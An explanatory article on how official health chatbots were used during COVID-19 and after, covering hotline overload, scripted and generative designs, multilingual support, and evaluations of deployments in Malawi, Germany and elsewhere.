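# Official health chatbots in emergencies and how their answers are kept current

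## What is an official health chatbot, and why do agencies use one in an emergency?

An official health chatbot is a text or voice system that a public health authority, such as a health ministry or a regional health service, uses to answer the public's questions in its own name. People reach it on the authority's website, in a messaging app or by telephone. Many agencies adopted these systems in 2020, when COVID-19 brought more questions than their telephone lines could handle. Most early ones followed fixed scripts, while newer ones use AI that composes its own answers.

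### The hotline problem

Quebec runs a telephone service, Info-Santé 811, where nurses give health advice. On 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization (WHO) called COVID-19 a pandemic, the line received 16,840 calls, compared with a daily average of about 6,000 in normal times (Siedlikowski, Noël and colleagues, 2021, *Chloe for COVID-19*). Global News reported that the volume of calls was causing technical trouble the next day, and that the health authorities were asking retired nurses and nurses on leave to help screen callers. They also asked people with only general questions to call a different number and leave 811 for people with symptoms.

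That second number made sense because people who contact a health line early in an outbreak often want information, and they want much the same information. *A COVID-19 call center for healthcare providers* (Glatman-Freedman, Bromberg and colleagues, 2020) reports 6,623 calls to an Israeli health ministry line between February and May 2020. The line was for professionals and separate from the ministry's public hotline, and most of the calls came from doctors and nurses. Home quarantine, the criteria for a suspected case and testing for the virus made up 56% of the questions. If physicians who could easily look up the guidelines still called about quarantine, it is understandable that the public did too.

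Siedlikowski and colleagues, who worked for the Canadian virtual-care company Dialogue, saw a similar pattern. They crowdsourced about 4,000 COVID-19 questions and sorted them into 40 groups with a clustering algorithm, which puts similarly worded questions together. The number of groups is partly the analyst's choice, but 40 answers is a manageable number to write.

Callers ask a short list of common questions, which changes during an emergency. On the Israeli line, questions about what counted as a suspected case made up between 14% and 47% of each week's total until the third week of March 2020, and no more than 7% from about the start of April. York Region, Ontario, had 19 people answering between 150 and 800 calls a day in March 2020, and a health official there told NewmarketToday that call topics were "evolving based on the news cycle". A year later, callers were also asking about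 vaccines. On an Indian helpline in May 2021, callers from cities tended to ask about vaccination and callers from rural areas about treatment, according to the review *Covid-19 hotlines, helplines and call centers*.

The answers also change. Israel's ministry often amended its guidelines, and Glatman-Freedman and colleagues noticed that calls usually rose after a news conference. Because an announcement both prompts calls and makes earlier answers wrong, call takers tend to be most likely to have outdated guidelines when the most people are calling. In Canada, the guidance also differed between provinces.

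More nurses would help, but a nurse takes one call at a time and few hotlines have nurses to spare. In July 2026, with no comparable emergency, Quebec's 811 line received 183,693 calls, up from 137,910 a year earlier. The 2026 figure is just under 6,000 calls a day, about the normal load in 2020, and CTV News put the average wait for a nurse at nearly 90 minutes. A line this busy in an ordinary summer has very little room for another surge like the one on 11 March.

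In *Chatbots in the fight against the COVID-19 pandemic*, Miner, Laranjo and Kocaballi (2020) argued for using chatbots in the first months of the pandemic. They wrote that a chatbot is available at any hour and can serve millions of people at the same time, in local languages, and that people who cannot read can use a voice version. It also gives one answer instead of a search engine's page of links, which they thought people might find less overwhelming.

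Their last point relates to what WHO calls an infodemic, an excess of information, true and false, during an outbreak. Rumours about the virus spread through the same messaging apps people used to talk to their families. Fournier-Tombs and McHardy (2023), in *A Medical Ethics Framework for Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a chatbot let an authority put its own answer in those apps. Rambaud, van Woerden and colleagues (2023), who ran a chatbot for WHO's European office and the UN children's agency UNICEF, argue in *Building a Chatbot in a Pandemic* that if the public gets no evidence-based information at once, even while much is still uncertain, misinformation fills the gap.

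Chatbots do not reach everyone. In *Chatbots and COVID-19* (2024), Arnold, Purnat and colleagues, most of them WHO staff, warn that mobile data is unreliable and expensive in many places and that age and language exclude some people. An agency that moved its effort from the telephone to a chatbot could give the best service to the people who least need it.

### Three kinds of system, one question

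On 12 March 2020, Quebec's premier, François Legault, asked everyone returning from abroad to isolate themselves for 14 days and made this compulsory for government employees, as CTV News reported in *COVID-19: 13 cases now confirmed in Quebec*. If someone in Quebec had asked that evening, "How long must I stay home?", the right answer would have depended on whether they had travelled and, taking "must" literally, whether they worked for the government.

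A scripted chatbot can send only replies that people have written and approved in advance. Its software sorts each question into one of a fixed set of categories, called intents. For a question about how long to isolate, the intent might be "length of isolation", and the chatbot sends the text stored under that heading, perhaps after asking whether the user has been abroad. *Leveraging conversational technology to answer common COVID-19 questions* (McKillop, South and colleagues, 2021) describes the approval step for the COVID-19 content of IBM's chatbot platform, Watson Assistant. Two physicians separately reviewed the intents and replies for the more stable, high-priority subjects, and a third helped to settle disagreements. A scripted chatbot can still sort a question into the wrong category and send the wrong reply. It will also keep giving "14 days" as the isolation period until somebody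 changes the entry.

A generative chatbot uses a language model to compose each reply. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it writes by repeating that prediction. The authority can approve the source pages, the standing instructions to the model and a sample of test answers, but no official reads each reply before the user does. Two people who ask the same question may get different wording. One may read that returning travellers "must" stay home for 14 days and the other that they "should". The difference matters because Legault's announcement ordered returning government staff to stay home but only asked other travellers to do so.

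Every language model has a training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. A model with a cutoff at the end of February 2020 would have no information about what Legault announced on 12 March. It could still produce a fluent answer from older advice or another country's, and readers could not tell from the style that the answer might be wrong.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short. Before the model writes an answer, a program searches a chosen set of documents, such as the ministry's current web pages, and picks out passages that seem relevant to the question. The system passes these to the model along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The agency can add new advice by updating the documents, without changing the model. An answer can be as current as the pages behind it if the search finds the right passage and the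 model's answer is faithful to it.

A general-purpose assistant is a commercial AI or voice assistant that answers health questions but isn't run by a health authority. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa. Some answers come only from the text the model was trained on. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) cites a hospital AI officer who says many of these tools now also search the web. This amounts to retrieval over the whole internet, so an assistant asked the Quebec question might return the province's page, a neighbouring province's, or a newspaper story from the week before. No health authority has approved the wording or chosen the pages.

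A health chatbot is official when a government takes responsibility for its answers. Siedlikowski and colleagues describe Chloe, a chatbot that gave Canadians federal and provincial advice based on where they lived. It was doing this in March 2020, before any government tool was running, but it was not official because it belonged to a private company, Dialogue, and no government had undertaken to keep it correct.

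### From 2020 to 2026

Institutions launched many chatbots quickly in response to COVID-19 in 2020. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) put a bot named Clara on its website, and WHO opened a service called Health Alert on WhatsApp. Fournier-Tombs and McHardy cite a review that found 61 chatbots deployed in response to COVID-19. The total in use was probably far higher, because a 2020 tally quoted in StateScoop's *Chatbot snapshot* (2024) found that nearly three quarters of US states had deployed chatbots for pandemic-related services, including unemployment claims. On IBM's platform alone, McKillop and colleagues had usage data for 37 institutions in nine countries, including 24 government agencies. Those chatbots sent more than 6.8 million messages between 30 March and 10 August 2020. The average institution went live within five working days, and a typical session had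 only two or three questions and replies. McKillop and colleagues, mostly IBM employees, did not measure whether people got their questions answered.

Arnold and colleagues remark that many of the bots they reviewed were closer to ordinary text messaging than to machine learning. Some bots were meant to be temporary. IBM had offered its platform free for an initial period of at least 90 days, and Chloe stopped receiving regular updates once official self-assessment tools had arrived. WHO declared the international emergency over in May 2023, and agencies dropped the temporary bots they no longer needed. By then HealthBuddy+, the European bot that Rambaud and colleagues ran, had grown from 7 languages to 16 and from about 20 approved answers to more than 200, but they were still writing that it needed long-term funding.

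Governments were slow to replace scripts with generative systems. In 2024 StateScoop found that most US state and local government websites were not yet switching fully to generative AI. By the autumn of 2026 the federal government had an AI chatbot, America.gov, which the physician Céline Gounder wrote about in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

Roughly three in ten American adults already use AI for health information. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% said they use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Pew Research Center, 2026). A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 adults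 in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. An earlier KFF poll found that 32% had done so in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). The three surveys used different questions, so the differences between their figures do not show a trend.

People formed these habits in ordinary times, largely with commercial products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the examples KFF gave in its question. They will probably keep them in an outbreak. An agency that opens a chatbot in the next emergency will find many citizens already asking the same questions of an assistant it doesn't control. Those citizens may also struggle to check the answers. In KFF's May survey, 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true health information from false when it came from an AI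 chatbot.

### Outdated answers and insecure answers

An outdated answer is official advice that has since been replaced. It is hard to spot because it appears under the official logo and was correct until recently. Someone who returned to Montreal on 13 March 2020 and got the advice from 10 March would have had no reason to doubt it.

An answer can also be insecure in two ways. First, it may be unsafe to follow, whoever wrote it. Miner and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in which 29% of the responses to health questions could have caused harm, and 16% could have led to a death, if the user had acted on them. We can't infer much from those percentages about current models, but people may still act on a confident wrong answer. Second, someone without authority may have altered the answer. A person who gets into a scripted chatbot's database and changes "14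 days" to "4 days" changes the advice that everyone who asks receives under the ministry's name.

Each of these errors is worse in a chatbot than on a hotline, because the chatbot repeats it to everyone who asks until somebody corrects it. A nurse working from an old guideline misinforms one caller at a time, and a colleague may overhear the mistake.

The obvious remedies also conflict with each other. An agency can shorten its update delay, the time between new official advice taking effect and the chatbot giving it, by letting more staff edit the answers immediately, without a second person's approval. But each additional account with editing access creates another opportunity for a mistake or an intrusion. Having two physicians check every change would stop many bad edits, but Quebec's travellers would then have had to wait for both checks before getting new advice on the evening of 12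 March 2020.

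## How does a scripted chatbot give approved answers in many languages?

The hardest technical part of a scripted chatbot is recognising what the user is asking. Writing and checking the approved texts probably takes more staff time, and each extra language adds to it.

### From question to reply

People reach the chatbot through a channel, such as a web page, a messaging app like WhatsApp, SMS or a telephone line. The channel limits the form of the reply. A web page can show buttons and links, a single SMS in the Latin alphabet holds 160 characters, and a telephone caller needs recorded or computer-generated speech. A chatbot can use several channels, as HealthBuddy+ did. WHO and UNICEF ran it for Europe and Central Asia through a website, a mobile app and links to four messaging services. Rambaud and colleagues counted about 3.8 million web users by January 2023, compared with 522,000 on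 Viber and 905 on WhatsApp. The web figure includes people who found the chatbot on national websites that had embedded it.

The simplest way to find out what someone wants is a menu, where each choice leads to a stored text. In a decision tree, the user answers a series of questions, and each answer determines the next question. Neither needs software that interprets language, because the user only picks from a list.

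Many people prefer to type a question in their own words, so the chatbot needs intent matching. Developers write several example questions, called training phrases, for each intent, and a program called a classifier learns from them. When a new message arrives, the classifier scores how well the message fits each intent, usually between 0 and 1. The developers also set a confidence threshold, the lowest score at which the chatbot may answer.

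Suppose a ministry's chatbot has a threshold of 0.7, and a user writes, "I tested positive today, how many days do I stay home?" The classifier gives 0.82 to "length of isolation", 0.11 to "where to get tested", and the remaining 0.07 to the other intents. Since 0.82 is above the threshold, the chatbot looks up that intent in its content store, the database of approved texts, and sends the version in the user's language.

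The same person then writes, "and my mum?" They could be asking whether their mother must isolate, needs a test or is safe to visit. The classifier gives 0.38 to "rules for people in the same household" and 0.29 to "visiting older relatives". Neither score reaches 0.7, so the chatbot uses its fallback, the action its developers chose for questions it can't match. It might offer those two topics as buttons, along with the hotline number.

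The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an unnecessary menu. If, for simplicity, a score of *p* means the match is right with probability *p*, and a wrong answer does harm *W*, then the expected harm from answering is (1 − *p*)*W*. If an unnecessary menu does harm *F*, the chatbot should answer only when (1 − *p*)*W* < *F*, or *p* > 1 − *F*/*W*. A threshold of 0.7 makes sense if a wrong answer is a little over three times as bad as an unnecessary menu. For a question about the dose of a medicine, where a wrong answer might be a hundred times as bad, the threshold should be 0.99. Real scores are often poor estimates of probability, so developers also have to test thresholds on messages from actual users.

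When a chatbot can't match a message to an answer, the last resort is to refer the user to a person. HealthBuddy+ could refer users to hotlines and local websites. An emergency number should appear at the start of the conversation so that someone who can't breathe doesn't have to get through a menu first. Staff can also read the unmatched messages and write new intents or better training phrases.

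The term "AI chatbot" can be misleading. *User Experience of COVID-19 Chatbots*, a review of earlier studies, divides chatbots into rule-based ones, which follow decision trees and set rules, and AI-based ones, which use machine learning. A chatbot with a trained classifier therefore counts as AI-based even if people wrote all its replies. Agencies that announced an "AI chatbot" in 2020 usually meant that software interpreted the question.

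*Local transplantation, adaptation, and creation of AI models for public health policy* (Fournier-Tombs, 2023) explains that replies are kept fixed to make them predictable. As long as nobody has tampered with the content store, no user will read a sentence that the software invented. But the people who approved the text did not approve its use for every message that the classifier might match to it. The message "my isolation is over, how long until I can visit my grandmother?" could also score 0.82 for "length of isolation", and the user would get a correct statement of the wrong rule. The score doesn't depend on whether the text is still in force either, so an entry that went out of date this morning will score just as high.

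### A menu: WHO Health Alert

WHO opened Health Alert on WhatsApp on 20 March 2020. *How WhatsApp became the tool of choice for WHO's COVID-19 messaging* (Cheney, 2020) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Facebook owned WhatsApp, suggested using the app. WhatsApp then suggested Turn.io, a software company owned by the South African non-profit Praekelt.org. Turn.io and Praekelt.org had already worked with South Africa's government on a COVID-19 helpline, and their page for health ministries, *COVID-19 HealthAlert*, offered the same kind of service free during the pandemic.

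A user who texted "hi" received a menu of topics, including the latest case numbers, ways to avoid infection, travel advice and common myths. WhatsApp announced that the service would be updated daily and would launch in English, with all six official United Nations languages available within weeks. An Arabic version followed on 27 March. In April, when the service had over 12 million users, Turn.io announced the addition of Hindi, Italian and Portuguese (Yeats, in *Hindi, Italian and Portuguese languages added to WHO Health Alert*). The service already ran in Arabic, English, French and Spanish, so it still lacked Chinese and Russian, the other two UN languages.

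Several of these languages had their own telephone number. Users sent an Arabic greeting to one number for Arabic, and "salut" to another for French. This identifies the language crudely but reliably, because it doesn't depend on detecting the language of a one-word message. However, WHO had to publicise each number separately, and users had to know which numbers were genuine. A later list from GCC Business News shows Bengali, Urdu and Swahili sharing the main English number. The links for Bengali and Urdu opened a chat with a greeting in that language already typed, which presumably determined which menu the chatbot sent.

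A menu is easy to check because staff can read every item, but it gives little help to someone whose question isn't on it. Andy Pattison, who managed WHO's digital work, told Cheney that people used Health Alert on the first day and then stopped using it. WhatsApp was wary of letting organisations send unsolicited messages, so in August 2020 WHO still had no way to tell earlier users that its advice had changed. Pattison also said that keeping the service current in every language was harder than launching it.

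Health Alert continued after the emergency. Reach Digital Health's *WHO Health Alert* describes a service that has reached over 14 million people on WhatsApp, offered COVID-19 updates in more than 19 languages and now also covers everyday health. If the 14 million figure counts the same thing as the 12 million of April 2020, most of the service's WhatsApp users joined within weeks of the launch. It now sends weekly updates and urgent alerts, often to regions with an outbreak or a natural disaster. In September 2026, WHO's *Contact us* page still listed the original English number.

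### A decision tree: the CDC's Self-Checker

CDC's Coronavirus Self-Checker, nicknamed Clara, was meant to help people decide whether they needed medical care. It used a decision tree that the agency had adapted from its 2013 plans for an influenza pandemic. The bot first told anyone with life-threatening symptoms to call 911. It then asked about factors such as age, symptoms, existing illnesses and contact with infected people, and ended with one of 18 care messages.

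Small differences in a user's answers could change the chatbot's advice. It would normally tell an adult under 65 with a single minor symptom to stay home and watch for changes. It would advise an adult of the same age to contact a medical provider if they had one COVID-19 symptom, worked in a nursing home or similar place, and had been close to an infected person.

CDC staff and contractors analysed 16.7 million completed conversations from March 2020 to April 2021 in *Engagement With the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Coronavirus Self-Checker* (2023). In 69% of them, the message was to take no action or to stay home and monitor symptoms, and in 29% it was to seek care. The rest sent users elsewhere. The analysts could not tell whether users followed the advice.

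They did find cases where the tree gave the wrong advice. In 461 conversations between 30 March and 27 April 2020, a user reported that someone's ribs were pulling in with each breath, a sign of serious difficulty breathing. The tool advised taking no action or staying home, using messages that CDC had approved for people who were less ill. CDC was repeatedly changing the tree at the time to keep up with its own guidance.

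The analysts put the error rate at 0.003% of all conversations. That figure is flattering because most users were in no danger. Among conversations about people with life-threatening symptoms, the rate was about 0.02%. The analysts had also set aside 17,606 conversations in which messages came out of order or users in the United States got advice meant for people abroad. Counting those as errors would raise the overall rate to about 0.1%, although some may have been faults in the records. Even the higher figure is low for a tool that CDC built in a hurry. The 461 cases are still worrying because the mistake affected people who needed help urgently, and a check that ran every combination of answers through the tree before each release should have caught it.

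On 28 March 2020 CDC published the whole decision tree, including the text of the messages, so that state and local agencies, hospitals and companies could build their own versions without having to write and review a tree from scratch. But CDC could not track who had copied it or whether they were keeping their copies up to date. On 5 June CDC removed the branch for children aged 2 to 17 because its guidance on children had changed, and it brought the branch back on 10 September. In between, the tool sent 218,873 conversations about children to the CDC website. A hospital that had copied the tree in May would have kept giving the old advice about children unless someone there noticed the change.

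### What each language requires

A scripted chatbot first needs a translation of every reply. HealthBuddy+ had more than 3,200 texts across its 16 languages, and a change to one answer could mean 16 edits. Its regional team used a fast and fairly cheap translation service, but staff in the country offices then had to check the technical terms and nuances of phrasing on top of their other work. At first some countries also did their own translations, and Rambaud and colleagues found it hard to keep track of which texts were ready. The answers also had to suit each country, since a question about quarantine has different answers in Bulgaria and Uzbekistan, whatever language it is asked in.

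A scripted chatbot needs to recognise questions in each language as well as have translated replies. During the pandemic, most developers managed this only in major languages. In *Global Readiness of Language Technology for Healthcare*, Mondal, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) looked at 54 COVID-19 chatbots from research papers and public use and found that 26 worked only in English.

They then tested how hard it would be to add other languages. They wrote 147 English questions for 14 intents and asked native speakers to translate them into 15 Asian and African languages. They trained classifiers on 76 of the questions and tested them on the other 71, using systems that included Google's and Microsoft's chatbot platforms.

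One inexpensive method is to keep a single English classifier and have software translate each incoming message into English. Compared with English, accuracy on Google's platform was less than 1% lower for Chinese but 41% lower for Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. On Microsoft's platform, accuracy for Hausa was 34% lower. The software mistranslated a Sinhala sentence about hay fever as one about gonorrhoea, and a Hausa question about how long to wear a mask as "How long will I impose sanctions?"

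Human-translated training phrases worked better for several of the less well-supported languages. On Google's platform, the loss fell from about 21% to 12% for Bengali and from 35% to 16% for Sinhala. This was also the most expensive method, and neither company's platform supported Hausa well enough to try it. With only 71 test questions, each mistake changes accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. Translation software has also improved since 2022, but an agency would still be unwise to assume that its chatbot recognises questions in an untested language.

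Even a language with good software may have dialects without it. The charity Translators without Borders learned this in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where people speak over 200 languages. In 2020 it launched Uji, a chatbot that took questions in French, Lingala and Congolese Swahili and replied in the same language. Uji is a borderline official chatbot because a charity developed it, but the charity worked with the Red Cross and with Kinshasa Digital, an agency already developing a chatbot with the health ministry. The charity filled Uji with approved messages, which it updated weekly.

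Most Swahili software is for the coastal dialect of Kenya and Tanzania, and a Congolese reader might not understand a test result written correctly in it. *Congolese Swahili Machine Translation for Humanitarian Response* (Öktem, DeLuca and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a "negative" test. The coastal dialect has a common word for "negative", *hasi*, but Congolese Swahili does not, so a translator has to write something like "if the test shows that someone is not sick".

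The charity's staff wrote Uji's replies in French and had them translated. To speed this up, Öktem and colleagues built software that translated the replies into Congolese Swahili, and a linguist corrected its drafts. For example, one French reply described cases of reinfection as "rares". The software translated this roughly as not easy to find, and the linguist changed it to "not often" found. Öktem and colleagues also tried using the software to translate Swahili-speaking users' messages into French for the staff. About 75% of those translations conveyed the main message. That is accurate enough to show staff what people are asking about, but not to send out health advice safely, because about a quarter of the messages would lose their main point.

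The team also needed people to test the matching in each language. Before the full launch, volunteers asked Uji questions and looked for replies that didn't fit. One reported that it was "getting harder to get an answer that doesn't match the question", according to Translators without Borders' *Conversations with chatbots*. Nearly 70% of users who answered a satisfaction survey found the information useful, though people who had given up on Uji were probably less likely to answer the survey.

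In April 2021 the charity launched a second chatbot, Shehu, in northeast Nigeria with the aid organisation Mercy Corps. It worked in English, Hausa and Kanuri, and Mercy Corps was supporting work on a fourth language, Shuwa Arabic (Mercy Corps, 2021). The two organisations began with residents and displaced people in Damboa and Maiduguri, and planned to adapt the content to what those users asked. Both chatbots remained small. Translators without Borders reports a total of just over 3,100 users and 15,800 messages, when Health Alert had millions of users. The comparison is a little unfair, because Uji and Shehu were for people whom a menu in English or French would not have served, but it suggests that each user in a less common language costs far more to reach.

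Rodrigue Bashizi, who led the testing of Uji, said that people in the Congo received videos about COVID-19 but couldn't open them because of poor connections and the cost of data. A text conversation on WhatsApp or Telegram uses very little data, and SMS works without the internet. Translators without Borders used a hotline called Viamo 321 for people with ordinary telephones, who could call to ask questions about COVID-19. It planned to study these questions and prepare responses with its partners (Translators without Borders' *TWB language services in the Democratic Republic of Congo* (2020)). It also published a glossary of more than 400 health terms in five languages, with recordings of how each is pronounced.

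Recorded speech makes scripted answers available to people who don't read. CLEAR Global's *Enabling Organizations with Language Technology* describes a kiosk for farmers in India, who asked questions aloud in their own language and got pre-recorded audio or pictures in reply. Health agencies could use the same design, and an official could approve each recording as they would a text. But changing "14 days" to "10 days" in an answer means making a new recording in every language.

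### Voice assistants in 2020

Millions of people already had a device that answered spoken questions, and the companies behind Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant could direct them to official information. *What Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant Say About the Coronavirus* (2020) reported that in early March 2020, Siri answered questions about the coronavirus with only a link to the CDC website.

Google removed coronavirus add-ons for its assistant on 9 March, and Amazon removed or restricted those for Alexa on 17 March. Siri gained a coronavirus assessment on 22 March, and Google Assistant gained a set of tips on 24 March. The companies could decide what information to pass on and when to update it. A health agency could correct its own website but had no direct way to correct an assistant's answer.

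Between March and May 2020, researchers asked several voice assistants 25 questions about the virus and collected 603 pairs of questions and answers. The assistants gave appropriate answers to most questions but did poorly on those that required background information. Their spoken answers mostly drew on trustworthy sources, and Alexa's were the most accurate. Siri and Google Assistant mainly displayed a list of search results, which would have been little use to someone who couldn't read. The study was done before voice assistants began using language models to compose their answers.

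## Do official chatbots relieve hotlines and inform the public?

Agencies that ran official chatbots during the pandemic usually published how many people had used them. High usage is weak evidence that a chatbot reduced calls to a hotline, because most of its users might not have phoned otherwise. It is also weak evidence that users became better informed.

### Counting calls that nobody made

Call relief is the number of hotline calls that people did not make because the chatbot settled their question. It has three parts:

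calls relieved = sessions × share of users who would otherwise have called × share of those users whose question the chatbot settled

Suppose a ministry's chatbot has 10,000 sessions in a week. If 20% of users would otherwise have called the hotline, and the chatbot settled the question for 60% of them, it saved the hotline 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 1,200 calls. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 5% of users would have called, the chatbot saved 300 calls.

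An agency can easily count sessions from the chatbot's logs, but it is much harder to measure what share of users would otherwise have called the hotline, because those calls were never made. The agency could ask users whether they would have phoned. A better method would be to open the chatbot first in randomly chosen districts and compare their call numbers with those of the other districts. Studies of official chatbots have rarely done either.

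Estimates of the last share usually come from a question at the end of the chat, which most people skip. *Effects of User-Reported Risk Factors and Follow-Up Care Activities on Satisfaction* (Singh, Schooley and Patel, 2023) analysed 82,222 chats with a COVID-19 chatbot run by Prisma Health, a hospital system in South Carolina. Only 9,931 users, about 12%, answered the question "Did you find this chat helpful?" People who gave up are probably underrepresented, as in the survey of Uji's users in the Congo.

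User satisfaction can also be much higher than the share of questions a chatbot resolves. Among surveyed users of a Thai government chatbot, 98% said they were likely to keep using it, but only 64% said it had answered their questions appropriately, according to the review *User Experience of COVID-19 Chatbots*. An agency that used 0.98 instead of 0.64 in the formula would overstate its call relief by about half.

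Even 0.64 might be too high, because the share in the formula should cover only people who would otherwise have called. These people probably have harder questions than someone who opens the chatbot out of curiosity. For example, a chatbot might settle 80% of all its questions but only 40% of those that would have reached a nurse.

The formula also leaves out work that a chatbot creates. At Prisma Health, 5,191 users clicked through from the chatbot towards a video visit and 2,215 towards an appointment with a local physician. Some of them needed care, so referring them was right, but staff still had to see them. An official chatbot that gives the hotline number when it can't match a question may also prompt calls from people who hadn't planned to phone.

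### Malawi: a national chatbot beside two telephone services

Malawi's health ministry launched a WhatsApp chatbot on 29 May 2020. Its menu, in English and Chichewa, offered case statistics, general information about COVID-19 and a way to register as a suspected case. In *Describing a National Chatbot Deployed by the Ministry of Health in Malawi*, Ndemera, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) analysed the chatbot's logs up to 5 May 2023, when WHO declared the emergency over, and compared them with the records of two telephone services.

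People accessed the chatbot 347,117 times and made 86,683 calls to the telephone services. Of these calls, 79,947 went to Chipatala cha pa Foni, a free health line that had existed since 2009, and 6,736 went to the call centre of the national emergency operations centre. About half of the calls (44,214) concerned COVID-19.

The chatbot recorded 347,117 accesses, four for every call to the hotline, or nearly eight for every call about COVID-19. These figures don't show how many people used the chatbot, because an access is a single entry into one of its functions and the logs don't identify users. Someone who checked the case count, read about symptoms and switched to Chichewa made three accesses.

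Case statistics accounted for 245,895 accesses, or 70.8% of the total. Few people would call a health line to ask for the national case count, so these accesses probably replaced very few calls. General information about COVID-19, such as symptoms, treatment and danger signs, is closer to what people ask by phone. It drew 25,262 accesses in three years.

If we count each of the 25,262 accesses as a session, which is generous, and reuse the invented shares of 0.2 and 0.6, the chatbot replaced about 3,000 calls, or between four and five for each day it ran. The true figure could be several times higher or lower. Even if every access had replaced a call, the total would still be well below the 44,214 COVID-19 calls that staff took.

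The case for the chatbot is stronger on its busiest day. On 19 July 2020, during the first wave, it had 9,493 accesses, 1,232 of them for information about the disease. The two telephone services averaged about 80 calls a day between them over the whole period, and could not have taken on 1,232 extra questions in one day. Without the chatbot, many of those users would have gone without an answer or found one elsewhere, so that day it served the public more than it relieved the hotline.

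Sick people seem to have preferred the telephone to the chatbot, but the evidence is inconsistent. Chipatala cha pa Foni received 2,196 calls from people reporting symptoms such as fever and cough. Ndemera and colleagues count only 2 symptom reports through the chatbot, and suggest that people may prefer a human for personal matters. Yet they also count 3,981 completed registrations of suspected cases in the chatbot's patient-reporting service, where users could report symptoms. They don't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps almost everyone registered without going on to report symptoms, or perhaps the software failed to record the reports. Without an explanation, the figure of 2 is poor evidence of what people prefer.

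The chatbot was also unavailable for much of the pandemic, 407 of 1,070 days (38%) by Ndemera and colleagues' count. But the dates they give for the three outages add up to only 384 days. The 23-day difference equals the length of the first outage, so they may have counted it twice.

The chatbot's longest outage by far ran from 1 February to 16 December 2021. The emergency call centre closed on 27 February because of unpaid bills and did not reopen until 3 July. When Malawi gave its first COVID-19 vaccinations on 11 March, Chipatala cha pa Foni was the only one of the three services still working. Second doses began on 4 June, while the other two were still down. The chatbot's vaccine functions arrived in December, nine months after the first doses, and were accessed 3,179 times by May 2023, but only 644 times for the frequently asked questions about vaccines.

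If the chatbot had been saving many calls, Chipatala cha pa Foni should have become busier during the outage, which lasted more than ten months. Ndemera and colleagues plotted the use of all three services over time but did not estimate this effect. It would have been hard to isolate because the call centre closed during the same months and the epidemic rose and fell.

### Germany: a bot that answers the telephone first

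CovBot was a voicebot, a scripted chatbot that people talk to by telephone. Twenty of Germany's roughly 400 local health authorities, together serving 6.1 million residents, used it. The federal health ministry paid for it, and the company Aaron built it. *Prospective mixed-methods study evaluating the potential of a voicebot (CovBot)* (Voelskow, Meßner and colleagues, 2023) followed it from February 2021 to February 2022 using call records, interviews and surveys.

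Every caller reached the bot first, even when staff were free. Software turned the caller's speech into text and searched it for keywords. If that failed, a trained classifier tried to identify the caller's intent. The bot then read out the approved answer in a synthetic voice. If the authority had switched on forwarding, callers could ask for a member of staff when the bot had twice failed to recognise their request or when they wanted more than the answer. The bot could handle only one question per call.

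This arrangement removes most of the difficulty in the call relief formula, because everyone who spoke to CovBot had already phoned and nobody has to guess how many users would have called. During office hours, relief is the number of calls multiplied by the share that the bot settled. This doesn't apply at night and at weekends, when no staff would have answered. Some authorities valued the bot for those hours, but it saves staff time then only if the callers would otherwise have tried again during office hours.

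CovBot took 1,184,462 calls during the study. Callers hung up immediately in 15% of calls. The bot recognised an intent in 55% and gave an answer in 48%. In 32% of all calls, the caller hung up after hearing the answer. At the median authority, 51% of callers asked for a person. The study's abstract describes these calls as forwarded, but its detailed results show that 37% of forwarding attempts failed. Roughly a third of callers therefore reached a person, and nearly a fifth asked for one but didn't get through.

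CovBot settled about 379,000 calls if everyone who hung up after an answer was satisfied. But some had surely given up, and anyone who rang back was recorded as a new call. Voelskow and colleagues concluded that they could not measure how many calls the bot had conclusively answered. Meanwhile, Aaron had been showing the authorities the share of calls forwarded to staff. Some employees took a low share as proof that the bot was working, although callers who hung up in frustration also lowered it.

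Hotline staff became less enthusiastic about CovBot after using it. Before the launch, 97 of 162 employees (60%) expected a noticeable reduction in their workload. Two to three months afterwards, 39 of 104 (38%) said they had noticed one, and 22 disagreed. About two thirds of the second group thought any reduction was due to the fall in COVID-19 cases rather than CovBot. In interviews, most staff felt that CovBot had relieved the hotline, but some interviewees had been responsible for introducing it.

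These opinions depend partly on when Voelskow and colleagues asked for them. Most employees filled in the second questionnaire in early August 2021, just after the study's quietest month, when the bot took 41,752 calls. The caller survey ran from 2 November to 5 December, at the busiest time. There were 284,000 calls in November alone, and overloaded lines caused technical faults. Of the 190 callers who completed the survey, 26% said the bot had resolved their concern and 46% said it had not recognised their concern. The 26% is not far below the 32% of calls that ended after an answer. But only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, and we can't tell whether they were typical.

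One authority had wanted CovBot to provide extra capacity during surges in calls, but stopped using it in November because the sharp rise in calls had caused technical problems.

Voelskow and colleagues also arranged 300 test calls. In 191 of them, the tester asked about a subject that the bot covered. The bot recognised 80% of these questions at the first attempt and 87% after the tester rephrased them. The other 109 calls were about subjects outside its script, such as the health examination that German children have before starting school. The bot wrongly matched 29% of these to one of its COVID-19 intents. A parent who asked about the school examination could therefore hear an approved text about the virus, and the call would look like an answered question in the records.

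Voelskow and colleagues see the greatest potential for voicebots early in an emergency, while questions are still simple and predictable. Staff at three authorities that tried the voicebot CovBot from September 2020 noticed fewer calls with routine questions. By the summer of 2021, the staff interviewed said, callers already knew the basics and wanted advice about their own circumstances, which a script handles badly.

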